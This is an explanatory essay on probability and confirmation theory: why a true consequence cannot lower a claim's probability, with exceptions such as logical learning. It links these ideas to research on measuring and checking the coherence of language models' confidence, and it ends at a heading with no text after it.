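# Should learning what a claim implies ever reduce confidence in it?

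## What is confidence in a claim, and how is it read from a language model?

In probability theory, learning that a consequence of a claim is true can never make the claim less probable. Take the claim that Anna is in Paris. If she is, she is in France. Someone who thinks Paris fairly likely and then learns that Anna is in France can cross off Rome, Berlin and her flat in Leeds, but loses none of the cases in which she is in Paris. Confidence in Paris should rise, or stay where it was if France was never in doubt. (A friend's remark that she is "somewhere in France" is a trickier matter, because the vagueness may itself be a clue.)

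Researchers now ask whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, follow this rule. Some plans for safer AI depend on the answer. Potash's *Latent Coherence* (2026) describes one of them, the Scientist AI of the research organisation LawZero, which would only assign probabilities to statements and not pursue goals. Such a system is of little use if its probabilities change with the way someone splits up the question. Other researchers want models to do science. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, point out that generating hypotheses and designing experiments both require a system to keep revising its beliefs as results come in. A model would do this work badly if its confidence in a theory dropped whenever one of the theory's predictions came true. People also explain what models do by what the models supposedly believe, but Smolin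 and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, note that the field has lacked a systematic way to test whether the concept of belief fits.

### Credence and conditional probability

Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a statement a credence and write it as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The traditional account, which Filbry and colleagues adopt, interprets this number in terms of betting. Someone with a credence of 0.4 in a claim should pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the claim is true. But people's bets don't always match their credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* observes that a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a cheap bet on something they are sure of.

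Suppose Anna's sister has a credence of 0.4 that Anna is in Paris, 0.2 that she is elsewhere in France and 0.4 that she is abroad. Her credence in France is then 0.6. The conditional probability of Paris given France is the share of the France cases that are also Paris cases:

P(Paris | France) = P(Paris and France) / P(France) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

The upright bar means "given". If the sister now learns that Anna is in France, and nothing else, the standard advice is to drop the credence in "abroad" to zero and multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1. The credence in Paris rises to 0.67 and the credence in the rest of France to 0.33. Philosophers call this procedure conditionalization. The condition "and nothing else" matters a lot, because real news usually comes with extra information about who is speaking and why.

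### Entailment, support and a looser usage

A claim entails a consequence if the consequence is true in every possible case where the claim is true. Two rules follow for anyone whose credences obey the laws of probability. The ordering rule is that their credence in a claim must not be higher than their credence in any of its consequences. For example, they should not think it more likely that someone is in Paris than that the person is in France. The updating rule is that learning for certain that a consequence is true must not lower their credence in the claim.

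The inference from "Anna is in Paris" to "Anna is in France" depends on the content of the sentences, not just their form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* calls such inferences "material" and gives the example of the step from "Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son" to "Peter is Greg's cousin". Besides the meanings of the words, the Paris inference requires the geographical fact that Paris is in France, and it requires "Paris" to mean the French city rather than the one in Texas. So when a language model gives "Anna is in Paris" a higher probability than "Anna is in France", it may lack the geographical fact, which is a different fault from having the fact and failing to apply it.

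Entailment is much stronger than support. Einstein's general relativity entails that the Sun bends passing starlight, so when the 1919 eclipse observations showed the bending, credence in the theory had to go up. A hundred sightings of black ravens seem to support the claim that the next raven will be black, but that claim entails nothing about the earlier hundred. In such a case, according to the entry on Bayesian epistemology, the laws of probability and conditionalization do not settle whether credence should go up or down, because the result depends on one's initial credences.

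Much of the research on how language models respond to evidence is about evidence that supports a claim. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions along with passages that help a reader reach the answer. The models' confidence rose, as one would hope, but the answer does not entail the passage, so a fall would not by itself have broken the updating rule.

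The word "entailment" also has a looser use in natural language inference, a long-standing test in which a system judges how two sentences relate. Annotators mark a pair as entailment if a typical reader of the first sentence would conclude that the second is most probably true. "Anna checked in to her hotel by the Louvre this morning" would probably pass as entailing "Anna is in Paris". But she could have taken an afternoon train to Brussels, so a sensible person could be 95% sure of the check-in and only 85% sure that she is in Paris. Anyone who tests the ordering rule on pairs labeled this way will therefore count some reasonable answers as violations.

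### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers cannot simply look up a language model's credence in a claim, and the model may have no credences at all. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) conclude that it is plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Researchers use four kinds of measurement, three of which Keeling and Street illustrate with the claim that David Fincher directed the film *Fight Club*.

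The simplest method is to ask the model. For example, the prompt is "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?", the model outputs "75%", and the researcher records 0.75. Some studies offer verbal labels instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, from "No chance" for anything under 0.1 to "Almost certain" for anything over 0.9. Asking assumes that the model has accurate access to its own confidence and can put it into numbers. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg give reason to doubt this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. The three formats hardly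 agreed, with rank correlations between −0.07 and 0.25 (1 would be perfect agreement). Under that scoring, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever confidence exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in more than a quarter of the cases where they had stated 90 or higher.

Researchers can also read confidence from token probabilities, without asking the model for a number. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researcher writes "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looks up the probability that the next token is "True". Usually this is then divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", which can hide how little probability the two answers received. If "True" had 6% and "False" 2%, the result would be 0.75 even though 92% of the probability had gone to other tokens. For this reason,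 *Probability Contracts* (2026) also records the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling. Researchers who use this method assume that the probability of a word can stand in for the probability of a fact, but Keeling and Street see no clear way to infer one from the other.

The surrounding text also affects measured confidence. In a related measurement, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open models had already given and computed the probability of each answer's tokens after different prompts. For the same answers, the average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

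Repeated sampling treats a model's confidence in an answer as the share of its replies that give that answer. If a model is asked "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and answers David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its measured confidence in Fincher is 0.40. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state the usually unspoken assumption that the spread of a model's replies matches its uncertainty about the world. The spread also depends on temperature, a setting the user picks. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. If two one-word answers have probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1, the first would turn up about 80% of the time at 0.8, the setting Ghosh and colleagues chose, and 90% of the time at 0.5, which Matta and colleagues chose. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature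 of 1 as the least arbitrary value, since models normally train at it, but add that nobody has yet given a positive reason why the replies should track credence even then.

A truth probe is a small classifier that scores how true a model represents a sentence as being. It uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes the sentence, rather than the model's output. For example, a researcher could run "The city of Paris is in France", a sentence from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), through the model, apply the probe at the last token and take a score of 0.97 as the model's confidence. Researchers train the probe on sentences they already know to be true or false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that sorted clear truths from clear falsehoods with 94% accuracy using a single layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open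 model.

A good score is harder to interpret. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model encodes. Ghosh and colleagues checked a slightly different kind of probe, which predicted whether a model's sampled answers to a question would disagree. They compared each probe, at the earliest layer where it worked, with a classifier that had access only to the words of the question. In nine of eleven groups of factual questions, the classifier did as well or better. Even a probe that does pick up the model's own information about truth may not pick up a degree of confidence, since the 0.97 could measure the probe's certainty in its classification rather than the model's confidence in the claim.

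These methods can give different results. When Ghosh and colleagues pooled their results, stated confidence had almost no correlation (0.09) with either sample agreement or the probes, though sample agreement and the probes agreed moderately with each other in most groups. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the best current systems. Still, if a researcher measures more confidence in the Paris claim than in the France claim, the model's underlying confidence may be incoherent, or the measurement may have failed to capture it. Matta and colleagues reply that either problem makes the numbers unusable for anyone who needs them to behave as probabilities.

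### Calibration and coherence

Most work on confidence in language models checks calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives statements 80% confidence, about 80% of them are true. But calibration is easy to achieve. Someone who is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, yet their confidence doesn't help a listener decide which answers to trust. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a forecaster on 100,000 questions, with a constant confidence of 0.5. Its calibration error was zero, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones exactly as well as chance.

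Real models do something close to this. On 842 questions, of which the Qwen models got 28% right, Ghosh and colleagues found a lower calibration error for stated confidence (0.037) than for sample agreement (0.070). But stated confidence achieved this by staying close to the models' average accuracy, and it was only half as good as sample agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones.

A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, and calibrated credences can still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to "Anna is in Paris" and 60% to "Anna is in France". These credences are incoherent, because Anna can't be in Paris without being in France. The forecaster is still perfectly calibrated if eight of the ten statements given 80% are true and six of the ten given 60% are true, because calibration depends only on the share of true statements in each group,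 not on how the two statements about Anna are related. Credences can also be coherent but badly calibrated. A man convinced that all his friends are in Paris, and therefore in France, is coherent on that point even if he is wrong about most of them.

Coherence can be checked without an answer key. Potash asked seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for the probability of an event and, in separate conversations, for the quantities needed to calculate it. When a model's direct answer was far from the calculated one, its average error against the true probability was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when the two agreed. Part of this difference follows from arithmetic, since two different numbers for one probability cannot both be right, but contradictions can still flag unreliable answers when nobody knows the truth.

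Obeying the ordering rule proves little on its own. Matta and colleagues found that a Qwen reasoning model's stated numbers and true-or-false token probabilities are so close to the extremes that they often pass such tests by default. A model that gave 0.99 to every statement would never rate "Anna is in Paris" above "Anna is in France", but it would also give 0.99 to "Anna is in Germany".

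## Why can a true consequence never make a claim less probable?

Anna's brother, who has heard less from her than her sister has, has a credence of 0.3 in the claim that she is in Paris and 0.6 in its consequence, that she is in France. The ordering rule and the updating rule both follow from comparing the cases in which each statement is true.

### The two proofs

Call the claim H and the consequence E. In some of the cases where E is true, H is true as well. In the others Anna is in Lyon, Marseille or somewhere else in France. Because H entails E, there are no H cases outside E, so

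P(E) = P(H) + P(E and not H)

When H implies E, P(E) is the sum of P(H) and the probability that E is true and H is false. For the brother, this is 0.6 = 0.3 + 0.3. A probability can't be negative, so P(H) can't be larger than P(E), which is the ordering rule.

For the updating rule, take the formula for conditional probability, P(H and E) / P(E). "Anna is in Paris and in France" is true in exactly the same cases as "Anna is in Paris", so P(H and E) is simply P(H):

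P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

Since P(E) is at most 1, dividing P(H) by it can't give a smaller number. When the brother learns that Anna is in France, his credence that she is in Paris rises from 0.3 to 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

He then learns that she is in the northern half of France. Paris is there, so this also follows from the claim. He had thought it 0.75 likely given that she was in France, so his credence in Paris rises from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67. Learning both facts at once would have given the same result, because 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and 0.3 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67. However many consequences he lists, the probability that all of them are true can't drop below the 0.3 he first gave to Paris. So after a long run of true ones, he is already nearly certain of the next, and learning it barely raises his credence in Paris.

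The mathematician George Pólya called this the "fundamental inductive pattern", in which A implies B, B is true, and A is therefore more credible. Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* points out an exception. Suppose trains from Hilversum to Amsterdam run every 15 minutes on Mondays. Finding that they run every 15 minutes today normally makes it more likely that today is Monday, but not if they do so every day of the week. The probability of the evidence, P(E), was then already 1, so the probability that today is Monday does not change.

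### Surprising consequences and false ones

By the same formula, learning a true consequence E multiplies the credence in the claim by 1/P(E), so the less the brother expected E, the more his credence rises. If he had given 0.9 to "Anna is in Europe", learning that would have raised his credence that she is in Paris only from 0.3 to 0.33. If he had given 0.4 to "Anna is in the Île-de-France", the region that includes Paris, learning that would have raised it to 0.75.

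Scientists like varied evidence because a true consequence supports a claim more when it was less likely beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) uses the example of the claim that all mammals carry a certain gene. Finding the gene in tigers and elephants supports the claim more than finding it in tigers and lions, since such different animals were less likely to share it. Suppose a biologist starts with a credence of 0.1 in the claim, 0.5 that both tigers and lions have the gene, and 0.25 that both tigers and elephants have it. Her credence in the claim rises to 0.2 if she finds the gene in tigers and lions, and to 0.4 if she finds it in tigers and elephants.

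However, a true consequence multiplies the probability of every claim that entails it by the same factor, so it can't help anyone choose between those claims. If the brother had given Lyon a probability of 0.1, the news that Anna is in France would raise Lyon to 0.17 and Paris to 0.5. Paris would still be three times as likely as Lyon.

If the consequence is false, so is the claim. Once the brother learns that Anna is not in France, his probability that she is in Paris falls to zero. Scientific theories are rarely refuted this quickly because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem emphasised, most of them entail observations only with the help of further assumptions. When wave theorists of light deduced one known effect after another, many particle theorists kept their theory and adjusted the other assumptions. A failed prediction refutes only the combination of the theory and its assumptions, and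 the updating rule guarantees that a successful prediction raises the probability only of that combination.

### The balance of expected evidence

Before any news arrives, the brother can work out where his credence in Paris might end up. He thinks there is a 0.6 chance that Anna is in France, in which case it will be 0.5, and a 0.4 chance that she isn't, in which case it will be 0. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the credence he has now:

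0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

This balance holds for any claim and any evidence, as long as the person updates by conditionalization. Suppose a true consequence did lower confidence, so that learning that Anna is in France reduced the brother's credence that she is in Paris to 0.2. That outcome would contribute only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to the average. The other outcome would have to contribute the missing 0.18, so after learning that Anna is *not* in France, the brother would need a credence of 0.18 / 0.4 = 0.45 that she is in Paris.

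People violate the balance in practice. The encyclopedia cites Robyn Dawes's worry about forensic psychiatrists who treat a child's report of abuse as evidence of the father's guilt, but who would also have treated a denial as evidence of guilt, on the theory that violence had frightened the child into it. If one answer raises the probability of guilt, the opposite answer has to lower it.

Despite this balance, a person can still predict which way their credence will probably move. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the example of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. Say they are 95% sure of the law and 96% sure that the next test will agree with it. Their credence will most likely rise to about 99%, but there is a 4% chance that it will fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 95%.

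### Betting against someone who breaks the rules

If the brother had a credence of 0.5 that Anna is in Paris but only 0.4 that she is in France, someone could take his money. This is the standard argument against such credences. It uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but together guarantee the person a loss. A bookmaker sells the brother, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if Anna is in Paris, and buys from him, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if she is in France. The brother is now down 10 cents and can't win it back, wherever Anna is.

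| Where Anna is | Brother collects on Paris | Brother pays out on France | Net result, with the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| Elsewhere in France | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Abroad | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

Filbry and colleagues show that with dollar tickets, the loss is always at least the gap between the two credences. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are by the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. In the brother's case this is 5 cents, because the bookmaker is guaranteed 10 cents on a combined stake of two dollars. It also equals the smallest correction that would make his credences coherent, which is to move both by 0.05, to 0.45.

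A bookmaker can also exploit violations of the updating rule, in two steps. Suppose the brother who gives 0.3 to Paris and 0.6 to France would drop to 0.2 for Paris on learning that Anna is in France. He buys the Paris ticket today for 30 cents. If Anna is not in France, the ticket is worthless and he loses 30 cents. If she is in France, he sells the ticket back to the bookmaker at his new price of 20 cents and loses 10. Philosophers call such a series of bets a diachronic Dutch book. Talbott (2001) gives an example with three wagers in which the bettor loses two cents whatever happens.

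The brother could refuse to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* raises this objection, and also notes that a bookmaker who reversed all the bets would hand him a guaranteed *gain*, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". So the argument can't be that incoherent people will end up poor. It works better as a way of exposing an inconsistency, which is how its inventors, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, understood incoherence. The France ticket pays out whenever the Paris ticket does, and in other cases too, yet the brother values it less. If he knows that Paris is in France, that is a mistake even if nobody ever offers him a bet.

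The argument also requires that having credences that obey the laws of probability protects a person from a guaranteed loss. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved in 1955 that it does, for any finite set of such bets.

### Evidence that raises a claim but lowers what it implies

Evidence for a claim can be evidence against something the claim implies, and the updating rule does not exclude this. Suppose someone draws a card from a standard pack and learns that it is black. The probability that it is the ace of spades doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. The ace of spades entails "the card is the ace of spades or red", but the probability of that statement falls from 27/52 to 1/26, because the 26 red cards that accounted for most of it have been eliminated. The ordering rule still holds, because the two statements are now equally probable.

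The same thing happens outside card games. The entry on confirmation describes a company that reports higher revenues. This supports the claim that revenues rose across its whole sector, but the company may have taken customers from a competitor. In a sector with two firms, there might be a 0.2 chance that both grew, a 0.4 chance that only the first did, and a 0.4 chance that only the second did. When the first firm reports growth, the probability that both grew rises from 0.2 to 0.33, while the probability that the second grew falls from 0.6 to 0.33.

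Examples like these cause trouble for an influential attempt to say what evidence is. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, proposed conditions for any theory of confirmation, the relation between evidence and the claims it supports:

- **Entailment condition:** evidence confirms whatever it entails.
- **Special consequence condition:** evidence that confirms a claim also confirms everything the claim entails.
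- **Consistency condition:** evidence never confirms two claims that can't both be true.

Hempel saw that the "converse consequence condition" can't be added to the others, though it looks just as natural. It says that evidence that confirms a claim also confirms any stronger claim that entails it. The evidence that snow is white entails itself, so it confirms itself. "Snow is white and the Moon is made of cheese" entails that snow is white, so the evidence confirms this longer statement too. But the longer statement entails that the Moon is made of cheese, so by the special consequence condition the evidence also confirms that the Moon is made of cheese. By the same steps, any statement would confirm any other.

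If "confirm" means "raise the probability of", the card example refutes the special consequence condition. The consistency condition also fails, as *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* notes. Learning that Anna is in France raises both the probability that she is in Paris and the probability that she is in Lyon, although she can't be in both.

Hempel's special consequence condition holds if "confirm" means "make more probable than not", a sense that Rudolf Carnap called firmness. It follows from the ordering rule, since whatever a claim entails is at least as probable as the claim. But a true prediction may not confirm a claim in this sense. The news from France raised the brother's credence in Paris from 0.3 to 0.5, which is still not above one half. The updating rule is about rises in probability and leaves open whether the claim ends up probable, so a true consequence can double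 a credence of one in a million and still leave the claim almost certainly false.

### Tacking on something irrelevant

A longstanding objection is that the updating rule makes support too easy to get. "Anna is in Paris and it is raining in Tokyo" also entails that Anna is in France. If the brother gives rain in Tokyo a 0.5 chance, independent of Anna's travels, the combined claim starts at 0.15 and rises to 0.25 when he learns that she is in France. According to the objection, news about Anna should not support a claim about Japanese weather, and if it does, anyone can attach a theory they like to a well-tested one and say that the combination has passed all the tests.

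Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, accept that the combined claim becomes more probable but deny that this is a problem. The credence in rain stays at 0.5, so the evidence doesn't support the part that someone tacked on. The combined claim also gains only 0.10, while the claim about Paris alone gains 0.20.

Whether the combined claim gains less depends on how one measures support. Measured by ratio, both claims gain equally, since the probability of each grows by a factor of 1.67. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a near-consensus that the ratio is a poor measure of support, and on the main alternatives the combined claim gains less. But the point about rain doesn't depend on the measure, and it is enough to show that the pet theory can't borrow support.

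### Ordering, updating and closure

In an ordering test, researchers ask a language model separately for its credences in a claim and in a consequence of that claim, then compare them. In an updating test, they measure the model's credence in the claim, tell it that the consequence is true, and measure again. A model could pass either test and fail the other. It might give 0.3 to the claim that Anna is in Paris and 0.6 to the claim that she is in France, which is the right order, but then lower Paris to 0.2 when told that she is in France. Or it might start with 0.5 for Paris and 0.4 for France, which is the wrong order, and still raise Paris when told that she is in France.

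A closure test checks acceptance, not degrees of confidence. Closure means accepting whatever follows from the statements one already accepts. For example, a model that answers "yes" to "Is Anna in Paris?" should also answer "yes" to "Is Anna in France?" With a single premise, closure is as strict as the ordering rule. If accepting a statement means having a credence of at least 0.9 in it, then anyone who accepts a claim must also have a credence of at least 0.9 in its consequence, and so must accept the consequence too.

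With many premises, closure becomes much less reasonable. Suppose a historian writes a book of 300 factual statements, checks each one, and is 99% sure of each. She accepts them all, but in the preface she apologises for the errors the book no doubt contains. She is right to apologise. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 statements are true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So she rejects the conclusion that they are all true, even though it follows from statements she accepts. The philosopher David Makinson published this puzzle, known as the preface paradox, in 1965.

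Some philosophers respond by giving up closure for large sets of premises, and others by denying that high credence is enough for acceptance. There is no paradox if we consider only credences. The historian's small doubts add up, but the laws of probability limit the doubt about a conclusion to the sum of the doubts about its premises. If a model has a credence of 0.9 in each of two premises, its credence in anything they jointly entail must be at least 0.8. With ten such premises, the minimum is zero. A model that answers "yes" to ten premises and "no" to their conclusion may therefore be coherent, and a researcher can't tell without knowing how confident it was in each answer.

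## When is it reasonable for confidence to fall?

The updating rule applies to a person who has noticed that the claim implies the consequence, and who becomes certain of the consequence while learning nothing else. But people often overlook the implication, hear about the consequence from a speaker who could have said more, or begin to doubt a consequence they used to believe. In these cases, their confidence in the claim can fall even if they respond to the news correctly.

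### Overlooking an implication

Anna's father vaguely remembers that she is flying home on a Friday the 13th, and his credence in this is 0.60. His credence that the month of her flight begins on a Sunday is only 0.30. But the first claim implies the second, because if the 13th is a Friday, so is the 6th, which makes the 1st a Sunday. The father has never worked this out, so he thinks Anna may well fly on a Friday the 13th in a month that begins on some other day.

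Then he does the count. This is logical learning, which means finding out that one statement follows from another. He has learned nothing about Anna's plans, but he has to rule out a case he had given 0.40 credence and scale up his credence in the others. Later he finds out that the month does begin on a Sunday.

| Case | At first | After the count | After learning that the month begins on a Sunday |
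|---|---|---|---|
| Friday the 13th, month begins on a Sunday | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Friday the 13th, month begins on another day | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Another date, month begins on a Sunday | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Another date, month begins on another day | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Total for Friday the 13th** | **0.60** | **0.33** | **0.67** |

The count lowers his credence in the claim from 0.60 to 0.33, and the news about the month then raises it to 0.67, as the updating rule requires.

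Crossing out "H and not E" can never raise the credence in H. Let a be the probability of "H and E" and b the probability of "H and not E", so that P(H) = a + b. Without the b cases the remaining total is 1 − b, and the new credence in H is a / (1 − b). The size of the fall is

(a + b) − a / (1 − b) = b × (1 − a − b) / (1 − b)

No term on the right-hand side can be negative, because a + b is a probability and so is at most 1. For the father, that side equals 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.27. The credence stays the same only if b was already zero or the person was already certain of H.

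Anna's aunt also gives 0.60 to Friday the 13th and 0.30 to a month that begins on a Sunday, but she has miscounted and is almost sure that the 13th of such a month falls on a Saturday.

| Case | At first | After learning that the month begins on a Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Friday the 13th, month begins on a Sunday | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Friday the 13th, month begins on another day | 0.55 | 0 |
| Another date, month begins on a Sunday | 0.25 | 0.83 |
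| Another date, month begins on another day | 0.15 | 0 |
| **Total for Friday the 13th** | **0.60** | **0.17** |

When she learns that the month begins on a Sunday, her credence in the claim drops from 0.60 to 0.17. She conditionalized correctly on the credences she had, although anyone who knows the calendar would think she had broken the updating rule. Her mistake was the earlier miscount. If she had first ruled out the impossible case, her credence would have fallen to 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11, and the news about the month would then have raised it to 0.17. Both routes lead to the same number because they eliminate the same cases.

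However, crossing out a case may not be the best response to logical learning. Once the aunt sees that she miscounted, she no longer has any reason for the 0.05 either. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) considers a looser model, in which a person who discovers that H implies E only has to become certain of E given H and make their other credences fit. They may lower, keep or raise their credence in H. If the father's 0.60 came from a booking email and he had hardly thought about the month, he could sensibly keep the 0.60 and raise his credence in the consequence to 0.70. Learning that the month begins on a Sunday would then raise his credence in the claim to 0.60 / 0.70 ≈ 0.86.

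Garber counts this freedom against the looser model, since it gives a person no guidance. But the freedom is appropriate, because someone who discovers that two of their credences clash should change the one with less support, and the laws of probability don't determine which one that is.

### Is it irrational to miss an implication?

A bookmaker could sell the father a ticket on Friday the 13th for 60 cents and pay him 30 cents for a ticket on the month beginning on a Sunday. The father would lose at least 30 cents whatever happened. By the usual Dutch book argument, that guaranteed loss makes his first set of credences irrational. The same argument would make it irrational to be less than certain of any theorem of logic, however long its proof. Philosophers call this ideal logical omniscience.

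In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked which cases "whatever happened" should include. Before the count, the father has not ruled out that Anna will fly on a Friday the 13th in a month that begins on a Monday, in which case he would make 70 cents. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops Hacking's answer that a set of bets shows irrationality only if it loses in every case the person has not yet ruled out. A person can rule out cases by looking at the world or by reasoning. The father's credences pass this test at first, but they fail it once the count rules out the case in which he makes money.

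Pettigrew illustrates the change with three sentences, A, B and C, where C means "A or B". Someone who has not noticed this must consider eight combinations of true and false, and may have any credences, including a lower credence in C than in A. Once they see what C means, only four combinations remain, and their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in each of A and B. So the ordering rule applies to people who have seen the implication.

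Sinan Dogramaci objects that this view never requires anything of anyone, because any statement might be one that somebody has failed to rule out. Pettigrew replies that although there is no statement everyone must be certain of, each person must still be certain of whatever they have established themselves. Someone who has derived a formula many times and still has only 0.5 confidence in it is making a mistake.

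The view might also seem to reward laziness, since a person who never reasons never rules anything out. Pettigrew answers with a theorem of I. J. Good's. Someone who will act on their credences, and will update them by conditionalization, never expects free information to make their choices worse. Reasoning takes time and effort, but the person ought to do it when the expected benefit outweighs them. The father should spend ten seconds counting days before he bets on the date, but nobody would blame him for skipping a proof that takes a week.

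An ordinary reasoner can also get evidence that they have reasoned badly. In *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality*, Schwarz (2022) discusses someone who correctly works out that 23 × 17 = 391 and is then told, misleadingly, that they made a mistake. According to Schwarz, an ideal reasoner who knows they are ideal would ignore this, because the product could not be anything else. People who know that they sometimes make mistakes should become less confident. Similarly, the father could come to doubt his count, and with it the implication.

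### Evidence that everyone already had

Logical learning can also *raise* confidence in a claim, and the best-known examples come from physics. In the mid-nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier calculated that the point at which Mercury is closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than astronomers could explain with Newton's theory. In 1915 Einstein argued for general relativity by showing that it accounts for the shift. Clark Glymour points out in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian* (1980) that conditionalization cannot explain how this argument raised confidence in the theory. Physicists were already certain of the shift, so it could no longer raise their credence in any theory that implied it. Yet they found the argument very powerful, and Glymour guesses that the British would not have mounted their 1919 eclipse expedition without it.

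Bayesians can try to answer by asking how much the shift would have raised credence in the theory if nobody had known about it. Glymour replies that there is no definite credence to go back to, because belief in the discrepancy grew gradually. Simon Newcomb recalculated the shift around 1890 and got a substantially higher value than the earlier calculation, and both calculations cut off an infinite series without a proof that this was safe. Eric Doolittle confirmed Newcomb's figure by another method only in 1912.

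Garber's solution is that Einstein learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. In Garber's numerical example, a scientist is certain of E and assigns a probability of 0.4 to the theory, H, and 0.4 to the statement "H entails E".

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| **H is true** | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| **H is false** | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Proving the entailment rules out the right-hand column and raises the scientist's credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. The entailment supports the theory because this scientist thought it much more likely if the theory was true (0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75) than if it was false (0.1 / 0.6 ≈ 0.17).

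This does not contradict the proof that crossing out "H and not E" never raises credence in H. Anyone who is certain of E already gives "H and not E" a credence of zero, so crossing it out changes nothing. But as Pettigrew explains, "H entails E" means that this combination is impossible, not just that it isn't actual. Learning this further fact can raise or lower credence in H, depending on the starting credences. If the 0.3 and 0.1 in the top row were swapped and the bottom row were 0.3 and 0.3, learning of the entailment would lower credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.25.

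Garber proves that suitable credences always exist, but he doesn't show that Einstein or anyone else had them. He leaves it to historians to check whether the scientists were unsure of the entailment and whether discovering it convinced them. Glymour agrees that finding the connection between theory and evidence is what matters, but he thinks confirmation theory should study that connection and that degrees of belief are at best a by-product. *The problem of old evidence*, from Bayesian Spectacles, quotes Sprenger and Hartmann, who still count the problem among the "most troubling and persistent challenges" for Bayesian accounts of confirmation.

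### A market in unproved statements

Hacking and Garber describe what a reasoner may believe before spotting an implication, but not how to choose sensible credences. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm for choosing them. It assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities day by day while a separate program proves theorems.

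*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea using a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth a dollar if true and nothing if false. The reasoner's credence in a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast (in polynomial time) can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

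Suppose H implies E, but H costs 50 cents and E costs 40. A trader can then sell H and buy E, as the bookmaker did with the brother's tickets for Paris and France. Until someone proves the implication, the trader risks owing a dollar if H is true and E is false, so a trader with a limited budget for losses can make only so many such deals. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a proof that P and Q are not both true guarantees that one share of each is worth at most a dollar in total. Here, a proof that H implies E guarantees that the share of E will cover whatever the trader owes on H. The trader can then repeat the deal without risk, and would make unlimited profits if the price of H kept rising back above the price of E. A logical inductor must therefore stop pricing H above E.

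*Logical Induction* proves that the ordering rule holds in the limit, meaning that the probability a logical inductor assigns to H eventually settles at or below the probability it assigns to E. On any given day the probabilities can still be in the wrong order, and the probability of H can fall when E is proved. Even so, the probabilities are often sensible long before the proofs arrive. For example, if the late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular late digit being a 7.

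### Do such reasoners have probabilities at all?

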